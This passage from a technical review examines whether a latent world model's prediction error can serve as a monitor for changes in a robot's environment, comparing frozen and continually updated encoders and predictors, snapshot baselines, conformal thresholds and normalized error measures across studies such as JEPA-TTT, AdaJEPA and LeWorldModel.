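One possible explanation is that the robot changed its behaviour. Fine-tuning also trained the policy, and a slower or more regular gait may be easier to predict. Domberg and Schildbach saw a similar effect in the same study when they put socks on the rear wheels of a real model car to reduce their grip. The losses soon returned to their earlier levels as the car settled into driving slightly slower, which kept it from slipping. The error fell partly because the car stopped entering the situations that had changed.

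The other explanation is that the predictor improved. Fine-tuning used only data from after the damage, so the model could specialize in one damaged robot with one gait. In the two-room test by Zhang and colleagues, the error fell below its old baseline when only the predictor relearned. The same happened on two more of their eight changes of physics, both on Reacher, where the error rose from 1.27 to 2.12 and 2.00, then fell to 0.49 and 0.35.

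The two-feature example also gives a reason to doubt absorption here. In that example, the error settles slightly above its old level because the encoder had already chosen the most predictable feature. Absorption could push the error below the old level only if the earlier training was incomplete or the damage made something else more predictable. DreamerV3 is also trained to reconstruct the sensor readings from its latents, so dropping information about the leg would raise its reconstruction error. Domberg and Schildbach ran no control with a frozen encoder, which could have separated these explanations. The loss also does not always recover fully. When they moved the car's model from simulation to the real car, a gap in the dynamics loss remained after some 40,000 steps of fine-tuning.

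In *SE-JEPA*, Lin, Tu and colleagues (2026) provide evidence that accumulated updates to a live model can harm its performance. Their agent pushes blocks of various shapes and updates the last layers of its encoder and predictor as it acts. It succeeded on 62 of 100 goals when they reset the model after every episode, and on 48 when they carried the updates over from episode to episode. In a longer test, the agent practised with an I-shaped block for 350 episodes. With the updates carried over, it succeeded in 38% of tests on that shape, against 47% with resets, and in 34% of tests on the other six shapes, against 82% with resets.

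Encoder drift may have contributed to this, but the predictor is the more likely cause, since its learning rate was 50 times the encoder's. Lin and colleagues avoid part of the problem by encoding all stored experience with the original encoder, so their training data never mixes latents from different encoder versions. *Sandwich-Residuals* (2026) describes a similar precaution in SimDist, which keeps the targets stationary by freezing the encoder while it fine-tunes the predictor.

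Few experiments seem to have compared a live encoder with a frozen one on the same change, and the available ones measure planning performance. Zhang and colleagues ran the most direct comparison to check a rival method, *AdaJEPA*, which updates the encoder's last layers as well as the predictor. Over the same eight changes in physics, the average planning score was 0.2972 with the live encoder and 0.2989 with the frozen one. The live encoder did better on both PushT changes but worse on both TwoRoom changes. *GOALPOST* (2026) reports a similar result on blocks of seven shapes, where freezing the encoder changed the success rate of about 64% by 0.1 percentage points.

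These ties are weak evidence about absorption, because the encoders had almost no time to change. In their comparison, Zhang and colleagues reset the model to its original weights after every episode, and on three of the four tasks an episode allowed only about ten updates. None of these studies compared the error of a frozen encoder with that of a live one over a long run after a change. In such a run, absorption would appear as error that falls with the live encoder but stays high with the frozen one, even though the predictor keeps learning in both cases.

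## Monitoring with a frozen encoder

A frozen encoder always gives a stored picture of the shut door the same latent, even after a million more steps of experience. This restores premise 3 of the argument from a low error, because the baseline and the current error are distances in the same space. Latents of the open and shut doorways that were 3 apart when the encoder stopped training stay 3 apart. The spread of the latents over a stored set of observations can't shrink either, which helps with premise 2. Premise 1 becomes easier to check, because someone can encode pictures of open and shut doors once, before relying on the monitor, and confirm that the latents differ by more than twice the predictor's usual error.

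Premise 4, that the predictor has not relearned, depends on whether the predictor is frozen too. In the earlier example with a door and daylight, the latent was a single number that encoded the door's angle, and the baseline error was 0.0975. The error after each of the two faults depends on what keeps training:

| What keeps training | Door swings almost at random | Door swings to the opposite side at every step |
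|---|---|---|
| Encoder and predictor | 1.71, then 0.19 | 3.71, then 0.0975 (or 0.19 if the encoder switches to the daylight first) |
| Predictor only | 1.71, then 0.99 | 3.71, then 0.0975 |
| Nothing | 1.71 | 3.71 |

If the encoder is frozen so that it keeps encoding the door, the random swing holds the error at ten times the baseline, however long the predictor trains. The predictor can still learn the regular swing, which lowers the error again, so the error stays high after either fault only if the predictor is frozen too.

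### Freezing the whole model

Zollicoffer and colleagues did no training after the change in their experiments. They also wanted to avoid a hand-tuned alarm threshold, since tuning one requires some idea of what changes to expect. Their method instead compares surprise with a bound that the frozen model recomputes at every step.

DreamerV2 has two sources of information about the present: the current image x_t and a summary of the past, h_t. From both together it computes a distribution q over the latent z_t. It can also compute a distribution with the image withheld, or with an empty state h_0 in place of the history. The method measures how far q is from three of these reduced distributions:

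- S = KL(q ‖ p(z_t | h_t)), with the image withheld. This is the surprise.
- H = KL(q ‖ p(z_t | h_0, x_t)), with the history withheld.
- B = KL(q ‖ p(z_t | h_0)), with both withheld.

A step counts as novel when

S > B − H

Put another way, an ordinary step satisfies S + H ≤ B, so the cost of losing the image plus the cost of losing the history is no more than the cost of losing both. Writing out the two divergences on the right gives

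B − H = E_q[ln p(z_t | h_0, x_t) − ln p(z_t | h_0)]

This is how much the image, without any history, raises the log-probability of the latents that the full model favours.

Suppose that q is certain of one latent, so that each divergence is minus the logarithm of the probability given to that latent. If the empty state gives it 1% and the image alone gives it 50%, the bound is ln 50, or 3.91. The surprise exceeds this bound, and the alarm goes off, whenever the history gives the observed latent less than 2%. At the working door, the history gives the open doorway 95%, so the surprise is 0.05 and there is no alarm. At the broken door, the history gives the shut door 1%, so the surprise is 4.61 and the alarm goes off.

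The bound can also be negative if the model is further from q with the image alone than with no input. Surprise is never negative, so such a step always counts as novel.

Zollicoffer and colleagues connect the bound to posterior collapse, a failure in which the latent stops depending on the image. If the image has no effect once the history is withheld, H equals B, the bound is zero and any positive surprise raises an alarm. Something similar happened early in training in their grid world, where surprise exceeded the bound and every observation counted as novel until the model improved. But if the image has no effect even with the history present, the surprise is also zero and doesn't exceed the bound, so a completely collapsed model would raise no alarm.

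KL divergence doesn't obey the triangle inequality, so an ordinary step can violate the bound. Zollicoffer and colleagues describe the bound as a useful approximation.

Its false-alarm rate was at most 1% in every unchanged environment tested. The comparison method, RIQN, is an ensemble that predicts each feature of the observation and raises an alarm when its accumulated errors cross a tuned threshold. RIQN's false-alarm rate was 52% in the grid world with the door, and averaged 31% on Atari games and 28% on simulated robots. On the broken door, RIQN's scores were nearly as good as DreamerV2's surprise, with an AUC of 0.920 against 0.939. Much of RIQN's false-alarm problem therefore came from how it turned scores into alarms.

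The AUCs measure the surprise score without the bound. On all twelve changes to Atari games, surprise had the highest AUC or tied for it. The results on simulated robots were more mixed. When the joints of a four-legged robot became stiffer, the AUC was about 0.51, close to chance, and the alarm came about 90 to 113 steps late. When the pole on a balancing cart became heavier, RIQN had higher AUCs than surprise (0.915 and 0.890, against 0.799 and 0.774), although its false-alarm rate on that task reached 68%.

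A monitor that uses a frozen model can also raise false alarms on unchanged views that the agent rarely saw in training. In one grid world, Zollicoffer and colleagues disabled the goal and counted only contacts with the fake goal as novel. The monitor's accuracy was 49%, partly because it flagged such views, including the back of a door. When they trained the agent from both sides of the map, accuracy rose to 91%.

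### Freezing the encoder and training the predictor

An agent with a fully frozen model keeps making the same mistakes at the broken door. Zhang and colleagues let the agent adapt by training only LeWorldModel's predictor. They froze the encoder and a reward head, a small network that estimates the task score from a latent. Their method, JEPA-TTT, works as follows:

1. The planner uses the current predictor to choose actions, and the agent carries out the first few.
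2. The frozen encoder turns the resulting observations into target latents.
3. The new transitions join a store of everything the agent has seen since the change.
4. The predictor trains on a random batch from that store, and the planner uses the updated predictor for its next decision.

The predictor's weights carry over from one episode to the next. Because the reward head is frozen, the planner always scores a given latent the same way, so plans can improve only through better forecasts.

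Zhang and colleagues ran this for 500 episodes after each of eight changes in physics, two in each of four simulated tasks. The changes included rotated commands, delayed commands and a block that slid off in the wrong direction. Latent prediction error fell by 83% on average (range 45% to 99%). The best planning score, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from an average of 0.267 with the frozen predictor to 0.678. On six of the eight changes, it came within 0.08 of the score of a model trained from scratch on 3,000 episodes in the altered world.

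There are good reasons to read this fall in error as learning. The encoder was fixed, so the targets could not have become easier. Both predictors forecast the same recorded trajectories, so the error could not have fallen because the agent had started avoiding difficult situations, as the model car with socks on its wheels did when it slowed down. Planning improved along with prediction. Another 500 episodes in the unchanged worlds barely changed the average best score (0.679 before, 0.691 after), so extra practice alone doesn't explain the gains.

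In *Few-Shot Residual Adaptation of Pretrained Latent World Models*, Suliga, Vanjani and colleagues (2026) froze a whole world model and trained small correction modules inside its predictor and on its output. Their robot had to push a box straight ahead after a hidden weight had moved the box's centre of mass. Three practice episodes raised success on the real robot from 0% to 90%. When they replaced the hidden weight with a cloth under half of the track, success rose from 3.3% to 100%. These success rates are stronger evidence than the prediction error alone would have been.

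In simulation, they also trained the same modules on the ordinary box and tested them on the weighted one. These modules achieved 95.3% of the error reduction in the side camera's latents and 71.7% in the wrist camera's, but the robot succeeded in only 6% of runs, compared with 72% for modules trained on the weighted box. Most of the fall in error therefore came from correcting a general mismatch between the model and the scene that had little to do with the weight. With a fixed encoder and the same test data, a lower error means better forecasts, but the improvement may be unrelated to what changed in the scene.

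*ARCADE* (Yadav, Das and colleagues, 2025) updates even less. It trains an encoder offline, freezes it, and adjusts only a linear map from its latents to the part of a robot's motion that a basic physics model leaves unexplained. The targets are measured states, so they can't drift with the encoder. At each step, the method estimates the probability of an abrupt change and keeps several hypotheses about when changes occurred. It gives earlier evidence less weight under hypotheses that place a change at the current step, which lets the linear map adapt faster.

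They tested this on a simulated cart with a pole, using sudden pushes and reductions in mass. The cumulative prediction error was 5.83, compared with 10.28 without the change detection and 24.03 without any online learning. The hypotheses are also a dated record of likely changes, which remains after the forecasts have recovered. Their proof that the linear map converges to the right one assumes that the frozen latents already contain what the forecasts need and keep varying in every direction.

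### Why the monitor also needs a frozen predictor

When a predictor adapts well to a change, its error no longer shows that the change occurred. The results of Zhang and colleagues let us compare the two predictors as monitors. Each value in the table is a predictor's error in the altered world divided by the original model's error in the unchanged world. The encoder is the same within each task, so the units cancel.

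| Change | Frozen predictor | Predictor after 500 episodes |
|---|---|---|
| PushT: commands rotated | 17.5 | 1.9 |
| PushT: block's movement rotated | 3.1 | 1.7 |
| TwoRoom: commands rotated in vertical bands | 15.0 | 1.6 |
| TwoRoom: commands rotated in a grid pattern | 12.8 | 0.2 |
| Reacher: commands rotated by joint angle, first version | 1.7 | 0.4 |
| Reacher: commands rotated by joint angle, second version | 1.6 | 0.3 |
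| Cube: commands on different axes mixed | 99 | 11.6 |
| Cube: commands delayed and sent to the wrong axes | 99 | 5.0 |

All eight changes were still in force at the end. An alarm set at twice the baseline would have come on for six of them. It would have stayed on for all six with the frozen predictor, but with the adapted predictor it would have switched off for the four changes to PushT and TwoRoom and stayed on for the two changes to Cube. The alarm would never have come on for the two Reacher changes, where the original model already predicted poorly in the unchanged world and the error rose by only about 60%.

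A system can keep both the original predictor and a corrected version. Suliga and colleagues' correction modules start with no effect on the forecasts, and switching them off restores the original model. *SpikeWorld* (2026) likewise leaves its predictor frozen and stores corrections in a small external state. In such designs, the corrected forecast can guide the agent while the uncorrected one is used for monitoring.

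### Encoders that never trained on the agent's world

A frozen encoder taken from the agent's own training may already have discarded something important. An alternative is a general encoder trained on other images. The world model DINO-WM uses DINOv2, a large pretrained image encoder, and represents each frame as 256 patches of 384 numbers each. Only the predictor trains on the agent's experience, so the prediction loss can't make the encoder discard hard-to-predict features.

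Khan and Šiljak (2026), in *Nothing to Disagree About*, changed the physics partway through 200 simulated PushT runs and compared each run with an otherwise identical one without the change. The latent prediction error was 2.08 times as high when the floor became slippery, 1.30 times as high when friction increased, and 5.08 times as high at the moment the block was unexpectedly shoved.

They also tested a common alternative signal, the disagreement among several separately trained predictors. On the slippery floor, disagreement fell to 0.77 times its normal level, and an alarm based on it flagged 2% of runs, fewer than the 5% it flagged when nothing had changed. Unlike prediction error, disagreement doesn't compare forecasts with the observation that followed, so it can stay low when all the predictors are wrong in the same way.

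Another option is an encoder that has never been trained. Random network distillation, a 2018 method for exploration, uses a fixed network with random weights and trains a second network to reproduce its output for the same image. The error is high for images unlike those the second network has trained on, which draws the agent towards unfamiliar places. The target can't drift, but the method doesn't forecast what happens next. A shut door is a familiar image, so the error would stay low when the door failed to open. To detect the fault, the second network would have to predict the random features of the next image from the current image and the action, as in the frozen-feature agents that Burda and colleagues compared.

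### A snapshot beside a learning agent

If an agent needs to keep training its encoder as well as its predictor, the monitor can use a snapshot, a frozen copy of both networks that runs alongside the agent without influencing its actions. The procedure below is one simple version, where enc* and pred* are the frozen copies and an episode's score is its highest latent prediction error.

```
SET UP, while the environment is known to be normal
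    enc*, pred* = copies of the agent's encoder and predictor
    check that enc* separates the cases that matter (open and shut doors)
    for each of 99 normal episodes kept out of training:
        score = max over t of ||pred*(enc*(o_t), a_t) - enc*(o_(t+1))||^2
    threshold = largest of the 99 scores

AFTER EVERY NEW EPISODE
    compute and store its score, using enc* and pred*
    train the agent's own encoder and predictor as usual
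    if at least 3 of the last 5 scores exceed the threshold:
        raise the alarm and keep it on until someone reviews it

REPLACE THE SNAPSHOT only if
    someone has explained and recorded any alarm, and
    the agent's own losses and task performance have settled
  then
    archive enc*, pred*, the threshold and the 99 episodes
    repeat the set-up with new copies and 99 new episodes
```

The baseline episodes must stay out of training, because errors on training data are usually lower and would set the threshold too low. They should also come from several recording sessions. *How Uncertain Is My Action?* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used a frozen LeWorldModel to detect faults in how a robot carries out commands, and found that the model's error varied from one session to another. The paper proves that no number of episodes from a single session can reveal a fault smaller than this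 variation unless the monitor also has normal data from that session.

Conformal calibration sets the threshold from the ranks of the stored scores, without assuming a particular distribution. If a new normal episode is exchangeable with the 99 stored ones, meaning that their order carries no information, it has at most a 1 in 100 chance of scoring higher than all of them. *When World Models Lie* (Cao and Bansal, 2026) uses the same principle to limit how much world-model error a robot's safety filter allows for. It scores each stored episode by a high quantile of its errors, but the maximum error suits the door better because the agent may try the door in only one or two steps of an episode.

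Requiring three high scores out of five prevents one jammed door from raising the alarm. If normal episodes are independent, the chance that any given set of five raises a false alarm is about 1 in 18,000. The rule also delays the alarm, because the agent must first try the broken door in at least three episodes.

A fault can also lower the error. Li and colleagues point out that a weakened motor moves the robot less, and smaller movements can be easier to predict. A cautious monitor would therefore also have a lower limit, probably on the average error because the maximum depends on a single step. It would also store the error for each latent coordinate. When Domberg and Schildbach put socks on their model car's wheels, the error in its predicted turning rate rose sharply, but the average over all sensor readings barely moved. Their model predicted sensor readings, whose meaning is fixed,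 whereas latent coordinates can be compared over time only if the encoder is frozen.

A snapshot taken after the door breaks makes the broken door part of the new baseline, so replacing the snapshot on a timer would erase the change, as a target network gradually does. A rolling baseline has the same problem. Domberg and Schildbach used one, with the alarm set at three standard deviations from the rolling mean, which suited their purpose because the alarm only had to start fine-tuning. Their test for ending fine-tuning is also useful here. They required the losses to stay stable over time, since a loss can briefly reach its target while the model is still changing.

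For a model the size of LeWorldModel, the snapshot needs only about 60 megabytes of memory at 32-bit precision and one extra pass through each network per step.

Keeping the old snapshot also lets someone compare its error with the agent's on the same experience. When the door breaks, both errors jump. The agent's error may then fall as it trains, but the snapshot's stays high whenever the agent tries the door. If someone repairs the door, the snapshot's error returns to its baseline, while the error of an agent that has learned to predict a shut door rises again. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) uses a related comparison to guide exploration, between the current model's error and the expected error of the model before its last update. That earlier model is replaced at every update, so it can be used to measure recent learning but not as a long-term reference. The procedure keeps the old snapshot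 because it is the only model that can later be used to confirm that the door works as it originally did.

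## What a frozen encoder misses, and the case for updating it

Freezing the encoder guarantees premise 3, that the same encoder produced the baseline and the current error. But if its latents never contained the feature that changed, premise 1 fails, and later experience can't add the feature. A frozen encoder can also cause false alarms when only the look of a scene changes, for example when someone repaints a door that still opens. Both problems are reasons to let the encoder keep learning.

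### Features the encoder never learned

The selectively collapsed toy encoder records the lamp and the picture but not the door, so a monitor that relies on it would never detect the broken door, even with a better predictor or a better threshold.

A fault can still raise the prediction error indirectly, even if it first affects something the frozen encoder doesn't record. Suppose the encoder records the agent's position but not the state of the door. If the agent commands the door to open and it stays shut, the error stays low. When the agent then tries to walk through, the predictor forecasts a position beyond the doorway, but the agent is still in front of it, so the error rises. The monitor misses a fault completely only if the fault affects none of the features the encoder records.

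Maes and colleagues measured what LeWorldModel's latents contain by training probes, small networks that estimate a physical quantity from a latent. On Cube, the correlation between the estimated and true values was 0.999 for the cube's position but only 0.164 for its rotation about the vertical axis. A monitor built on this model could easily miss a cube that rotated in place. For DINO-WM, which has a large pretrained encoder, the correlation was only a little higher for the cube's rotation (0.304) but much higher for the rotation of the robot's gripper (0.917, compared with 0.213 for LeWorldModel). The faults a monitor can detect therefore depend partly on the encoder.

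Pretraining on video doesn't guarantee that physics is easy to read out from a model's representations. Hristov and colleagues trained linear probes on a large version of V-JEPA 2, a video-pretrained model. The probes identified which of four appearances a clip had about 98% of the time, but they distinguished physically possible events from impossible ones only about 58% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. The two accuracies aren't directly comparable, and the weak probe result doesn't show whether the model's own prediction error responds to impossible events.

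### Teleported and recoloured objects

LeWorldModel's surprise tests compare a change of physics with a change of appearance. In each of three environments, Maes and colleagues generated an ordinary trajectory, one where an object abruptly changed colour, and one where objects jumped to random positions. The altered object was the agent in TwoRoom and the cube in Cube. In PushT, the block changed colour, but both the block and the agent jumped.

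LeWorldModel's error rose significantly only after teleporting (p < 0.01 in a paired t-test), but the two comparison models behaved differently:

| Model | TwoRoom | PushT | Cube |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeWorldModel | teleport only | teleport only | teleport only |
| PLDM | both changes | both changes | neither consistently |
| DINO-WM | both changes | both changes | neither |

The entries show which changes raised the error significantly. DINO-WM's result on Cube is surprising, because a probe could recover the cube's position from its latents almost perfectly (a correlation of 0.998). Averaging the error over the whole frame may have diluted it. DINO-WM represents a frame as many separate patches, 196 of them in the version that *AdaJEPA* describes. If a small cube leaves four of these patches and appears in four others, the error in those eight patches must reach 25.5 times its usual level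 to double the frame's average. *Probing Where Surprise Happens* (2026) points out another problem, which is that a total over large regions or long periods makes it hard to tell whether the violation or something else in the scene raised the error. A monitor that keeps the error for each patch would partly avoid both problems.

LeWorldModel's weak response to colour helps if someone repaints the block, which still slides as before, but hurts if the colour matters, as with the locks that start to accept only blue keys. The same recolouring can be harmless for one object and important for another. *AdaJEPA* tested a PushT-trained model on scenes with a red block, a red target marker or a red agent. Adapting to the first two brought only modest gains, probably because the model used colour to distinguish the movable block from the fixed marker.

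The tests are also weaker evidence of insensitivity to colour than they may appear. A non-significant rise may still be real, and Hristov and colleagues did later find a rise. There is also no common scale for comparing the size of a colour change with the size of a jump.

Both changes in these tests happen in the middle of an episode, so one transition contains the change. If someone repaints the door red overnight, no transition contains the change. The predictor receives the latent of a red door and has to forecast another, so the error rises only to the extent that the model handles red doors worse. The surprise tests don't measure that lasting rise. They also don't cover a lasting change of rules, since the objects obeyed the usual physics again after the jump.

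### Updating the encoder while the agent acts

The method in *AdaJEPA*, which has the same name, works as follows:

1. The agent plans with the current model and carries out the first chunk of five actions.
2. It adds the resulting transition to a store of the five most recent ones.
3. It takes one gradient step to reduce the latent prediction error on that store, with a stop-gradient on the target latents.
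4. It plans again with the updated model.

Each episode starts from the pretrained weights. By default, the update changes the predictor's last block and the encoder's last stage, a small module that turns image features into the latent. The encoder's learning rate is a fiftieth of the predictor's. Removing the stop-gradient made little difference to planning, which suggests that an update this small is unlikely to cause collapse even without one.

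The benefit of updating the encoder depended on what had changed. When the agent had to push blocks of new shapes, a version with a frozen encoder did about as well as the others. Niu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *What Test-Time Training Corrects in Latent World Models?*, found the same on one familiar and one new shape, where updating the predictor, with or without the encoder, raised success by an average of 28.3 percentage points. But updating only the predictor worked less well when the images became blurred, noisy or dark, and when the agent had to cross mazes with new layouts.

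Noise and blur alter both the predictor's input latents and its target latents. The predictor can learn to compensate for a regular shift, but it can't restore detail that the encoder has lost in the blur, and this loss is the clearest reason to update the encoder.

The evidence from new mazes is harder to interpret. *AdaJEPA* gives these success rates over 150 episodes, with one planner that follows gradients and one that samples many plans:

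| Parts updated | Gradient planner | Sampling planner |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3% | 49.3% |
| Last predictor block and last encoder stage | 66.0% | 55.3% |
| First predictor block and last encoder stage | 78.7% | 70.7% |

The last two rows update the same part of the encoder, so the difference between them comes from the choice of predictor block. The frozen-encoder version updated only the last predictor block, so we don't know how well updating the first block would have worked with a frozen encoder. The rise from 53.3% to 78.7% therefore doesn't measure what the encoder update contributed.

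Updating may not repair premise 1 either. *AdaJEPA* acknowledges that these light updates may not be enough when a new environment requires features absent from the original training. A few gradient steps on the encoder's last stage can reweight the features that reach it, but they don't change the earlier stages, which extract features from pixels. An agent that needs to recognize a new kind of lock probably needs longer training of more of the encoder, which would also allow more drift.

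### The comparison with JEPA-TTT

Zhang and colleagues give a short reply to the case for updating. With JEPA-TTT, which trains only the predictor, a frozen encoder keeps the targets from drifting while the predictor learns. On the eight changes of physics described earlier, JEPA-TTT's best planning score averaged 0.678, against 0.297 for AdaJEPA. It would be easy to credit the frozen encoder with this large difference, but the methods differ in several other ways:

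| | AdaJEPA | JEPA-TTT |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder | last stage updated | frozen |
| Predictor | one block updated | all of it updated |
| Training data | five most recent transitions | everything since the change |
| At the end of an episode | original weights restored | new weights kept |
| Predictor's learning rate | 0.0005 | 0.00005 |

Zhang and colleagues ran two further experiments that separate some of these factors. In the first, freezing AdaJEPA's encoder changed its average score by only 0.0017, as described earlier. In the second, the encoder stayed frozen and every run made the same number of predictor updates. Restoring the original weights after each episode gave a score of 0.289, while keeping the updated weights gave 0.729. Nearly all of JEPA-TTT's advantage therefore seems to come from learning across episodes.

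The comparison may also have put an updated encoder at a disadvantage. Zhang and colleagues replaced AdaJEPA's goal images with a reward head they had trained on the original encoder's latents. If the encoder changes, that head receives latents it wasn't trained on. The measured effect of freezing was so small that this mismatch probably mattered little here, but it could matter more over a long run.

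Keeping the updated weights between episodes isn't always better. Niu and colleagues ran both methods on the models and tasks released with *AdaJEPA*. When the agent pushed blocks of seven shapes using the gradient planner, AdaJEPA succeeded in 67.7% of episodes and JEPA-TTT in 58.6%. Part of the model's error in this task differed from one episode to the next, so an old correction could do harm. Reusing the previous episode's correction lowered success by 25.7 points compared with fitting a new one. In the tests by Zhang and colleagues, the same change of physics applied in every episode, which favoured keeping the updated weights.

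On the unseen mazes, Niu and colleagues also tried a version of JEPA-TTT that updates after every chunk of actions. With the gradient planner, it reached 80.7%, compared with 65.3% for AdaJEPA's default version and 60.7% with no adaptation. Its encoder was frozen, so a model can improve greatly on new layouts without changing its encoder. However, this version had an advantage because it ran on each maze about 30 times and kept what it learned between runs.

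This leaves changes in appearance as the main reason to update an encoder. JEPA-TTT offers no competing result for such changes, because its experiments changed only the physics. Zhang and colleagues say their method isn't designed for simultaneous visual changes.

### Better planning, but a less useful alarm

These experiments all measure how well the agent plans, but none measures how often an alarm based on the adapted model's error would miss a change or go off when nothing has changed.

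In one *AdaJEPA* episode, random black and white pixels covered the images, and in another the agent had turned red. The prediction error fell in both as the model adapted, although the noise and the new colour were still there. The method is meant to reduce this error, but someone using the error as an alarm could wrongly conclude that the environment had returned to normal.

The error can fall even if the model hasn't learned what the agent's actions now do. Niu and colleagues split the error into an offset, which is the same for every action, and a part that depends on the action. They measured both by resetting the simulator to one state and trying nine chunks of actions from there. On a new block shape, AdaJEPA reduced the squared offset to 46% of its original size but the action-dependent part only to 93%.

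The broken door shows how this can mislead a monitor. Suppose a single number represents the door, with 0 for shut and 3 for open, and the agent can either command it to open or just wait. After the fault, the old model still predicts 3 for opening and 0 for waiting, but the true result is 0 both times. The average squared error is (9 + 0)/2 = 4.5. Subtracting the average error, 1.5, from both predictions changes them to 1.5 and −1.5, which halves the average squared error to 2.25. But the model still predicts a difference of 3 between two actions that now have the same effect.

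Adding the same correction to every forecast can still improve planning. The planner chooses actions whose forecasts are close to the goal's latent, so if every forecast is off by b, it steers the agent to a point that is off by b in the opposite direction. Removing b from the forecasts fixes this. Niu and colleagues took only the shared shift from a version of AdaJEPA that updates just the predictor, and added it to the original model's forecasts. This recovered 91% of the improvement in planning. So even when prediction error and planning both improve, the model may have learned little about the changed actions.

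AdaJEPA's encoder has little chance to adapt to a change because it is reset after each episode. According to Niu and colleagues, each update starts with a fresh Adam optimizer, whose first step moves a weight by at most about the learning rate. With an encoder learning rate of 0.00001 and 20 updates per episode, no encoder weight moves by more than about 0.0002 before the reset.

A simple precaution is to compare the error of the first forecast across episodes. Because of the reset, the original model always makes that forecast, so the errors are comparable. This helps little with the door unless the agent starts the episode in front of it.

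A model may still adapt when all its weights are frozen. The original model in *AdaJEPA* already performed well when the agent in the maze became lighter and moved faster, possibly because the predictor reads three past frames and could infer the new speed from them. If so, a monitor's error might rise for the first few frames and then fall with no training.

### Fixed detectors on a production line

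Factory inspection studies use longer sequences of updates than these planning experiments, and they measure detection directly. In *Does Continual Anomaly Detection Require Continual Training?*, Chae, Luo and colleagues (2026) studied systems that learn what normal products look like and flag defects. These systems must keep inspecting old products as new ones arrive. The researchers compared detectors that keep learning with detectors built once per product and then left unchanged.

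One family of anomaly detectors fits a Gaussian to an encoder's features of normal items and scores each image by how far its features lie from that Gaussian. On 12 products from the MVTec AD dataset, a version that kept training its encoder had an AUC of 92.6% just after learning each product, against 86.4% for a version with a fixed encoder. After the updated version had learned later products, its AUC on these 12 fell to 86.1%, so it no longer had an advantage. On a second dataset, VisA, the updated version ended at 61.5% and the fixed one at 79.4%.

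A third version kept the encoder frozen but re-estimated one shared Gaussian as products arrived, using new images and samples drawn from the old Gaussians. Its final AUC was 83.1% on MVTec AD and 75.3% on VisA, compared with 85.0% and 79.4% when every product kept its own Gaussian. Average detection performance on earlier products fell in all 15 runs on each dataset. The encoder's weights hadn't changed, so the decline came from the stored statistics.

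For example, suppose the feature is one number, and normal items of product A lie around 0 with a standard deviation of 1. A defective A at 3 is three standard deviations from the mean. Then product B arrives, with normal items around 4 and the same spread. A single Gaussian fitted to both products with equal weight has a mean of 2 and a variance of 1 + 4 = 5, so its standard deviation is 2.24. The defective A now looks more normal than a perfect A at 0, because it is only 0.45 standard deviations from the mean while the perfect one is 0.89 away.

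Anyone who freezes an encoder for monitoring should therefore also freeze the threshold and other stored statistics. Some of these statistics are inside the network. For example, LeWorldModel's encoder ends with batch normalization, which rescales each feature using a mean and a variance. If that layer recomputes them from new data, it can remove part of the change that the monitor should detect. Zhang and colleagues kept both the weights and these statistics fixed.

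The inspection results give only limited support for fixed monitors. The images are static photographs with no actions, and the normal appearance of each old product never changed. Chae and colleagues note that such a change would be a further reason to update that product's detector. In another family of detectors, training on all products together, with the real old images available, did better than using separate fixed detectors (98.9% against 95.7% on MVTec AD). Much of the damage from updating may therefore come from training without the old data.

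### One encoder for control, another for monitoring

An agent can use both kinds of encoder, adapting one for control and keeping a fixed copy, such as the snapshot described earlier, for the monitor. AdaJEPA's default update changes only the encoder's last stage, so the two encoders could share most of their computation. The agent would process each image once up to that stage, then pass the result through both the original and updated versions of it. The monitor would still need to run the original predictor separately, because its input latents would differ from those used for control.

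The fixed copy still misses the same features, but the adapting encoder may learn some of them. Once someone has confirmed that the environment is normal, a second snapshot, taken of the adapting encoder, can cover those features, and the first can be kept. Chae and colleagues extend their inspection system the same way, adding a detector for each new product and leaving the old ones unchanged.

An adapting agent also starts to behave differently, which can raise the snapshot's error even when the world hasn't changed. Wu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Two Actions from One State*, point out that recorded experience shows only one action from each state. Using a local linear model, they prove that such data can't determine an action's effect in any direction in which the agent never varied its behaviour. If the agent always approached the door slowly, the snapshot may forecast a fast approach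 badly. Wu and colleagues address this by returning a simulator to the same state and trying a second action. A real robot can't return to exactly the same state, but it can deliberately vary its actions before someone freezes the snapshot and sets the threshold.

A monitor that uses several snapshots should report each one's error separately, along with a record of which doors worked when that snapshot was frozen. Reporting only the lowest error can hide a broken door. A snapshot frozen after the door broke predicts that the door will stay shut, so its error stays low even when an older snapshot's error is high.

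## Tests that separate collapse, drift and real stability

If the snapshot's error has stayed high since the door broke while the live agent's error has fallen, the agent may have learned how the broken door behaves, or its encoder may have stopped representing the door. If both errors are low, the door may still work, or perhaps neither encoder ever represented it. These cases can be distinguished only by combining several measurements.

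Most of these tests need a reference set of observations and transitions recorded before the suspected change. The set should cover every feature that matters, so in the door example it needs images of the door both open and shut. It should include the observations, not just their latents, because later encoders will have to re-encode them.

### Error against simple baselines

The simplest correction divides the error by the variance of the target latents:

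normalized error = Σ‖pred(z_t, a_t) − z_(t+1)‖² / Σ‖z_(t+1) − μ‖²

Here μ is the mean target latent, and both sums run over many states. A forecast that always returned μ would score 1. The division cancels uniform shrinkage of the latents. *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents* (2026) reports latent error in this form.

Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, used one minus this ratio to compare three families of world model on simple control tasks. Across models, this score's rank correlation with the accuracy of the same forecasts in physical units was 0.81, compared with 0.71 for the raw distance. They warn that a collapsed model can still score well because its latents can be easy to predict. The wallpaper encoder is one example.

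The ratio also depends on the choice of states. If the door is now always shut, the new targets vary less even with the same encoder, so the ratio rises. Computing the variance from the re-encoded reference set avoids this.

A low normalized error may only mean that the latents change slowly. To check, compare the model with a forecast that copies the last latent:

lift = 1 − Σ‖pred(z_t, a_t) − z_(t+1)‖² / Σ‖z_t − z_(t+1)‖²

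A perfect model has a lift of 1, copying has a lift of 0, and a model worse than copying has a negative lift. The name comes from *Persistence Floors* (Surazhsky, Elovici and Brafman, 2026), which measured how well copying does on four released world models. On PushT, copying explained 81% of the variance of LeWorldModel's latents and the model itself explained 99.2%, for a lift of 0.96. In the paper's own navigation model, one predictor explained 97.94% of the variance and copying explained 99.62%, so the predictor's squared error was 5.4 times that of copying.

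Lift also removes an ambiguity in the normalized error. When a latent consists of many image patches, the variance can include differences between patches or between channels. Surazhsky and colleagues scored the same forecasts from an untrained predictor both ways. On a scale where 1 is a perfect forecast and 0 is no better than predicting the mean, the scores were −0.57 and 0.54. The lift was −28.39 both times, because the variance cancels.

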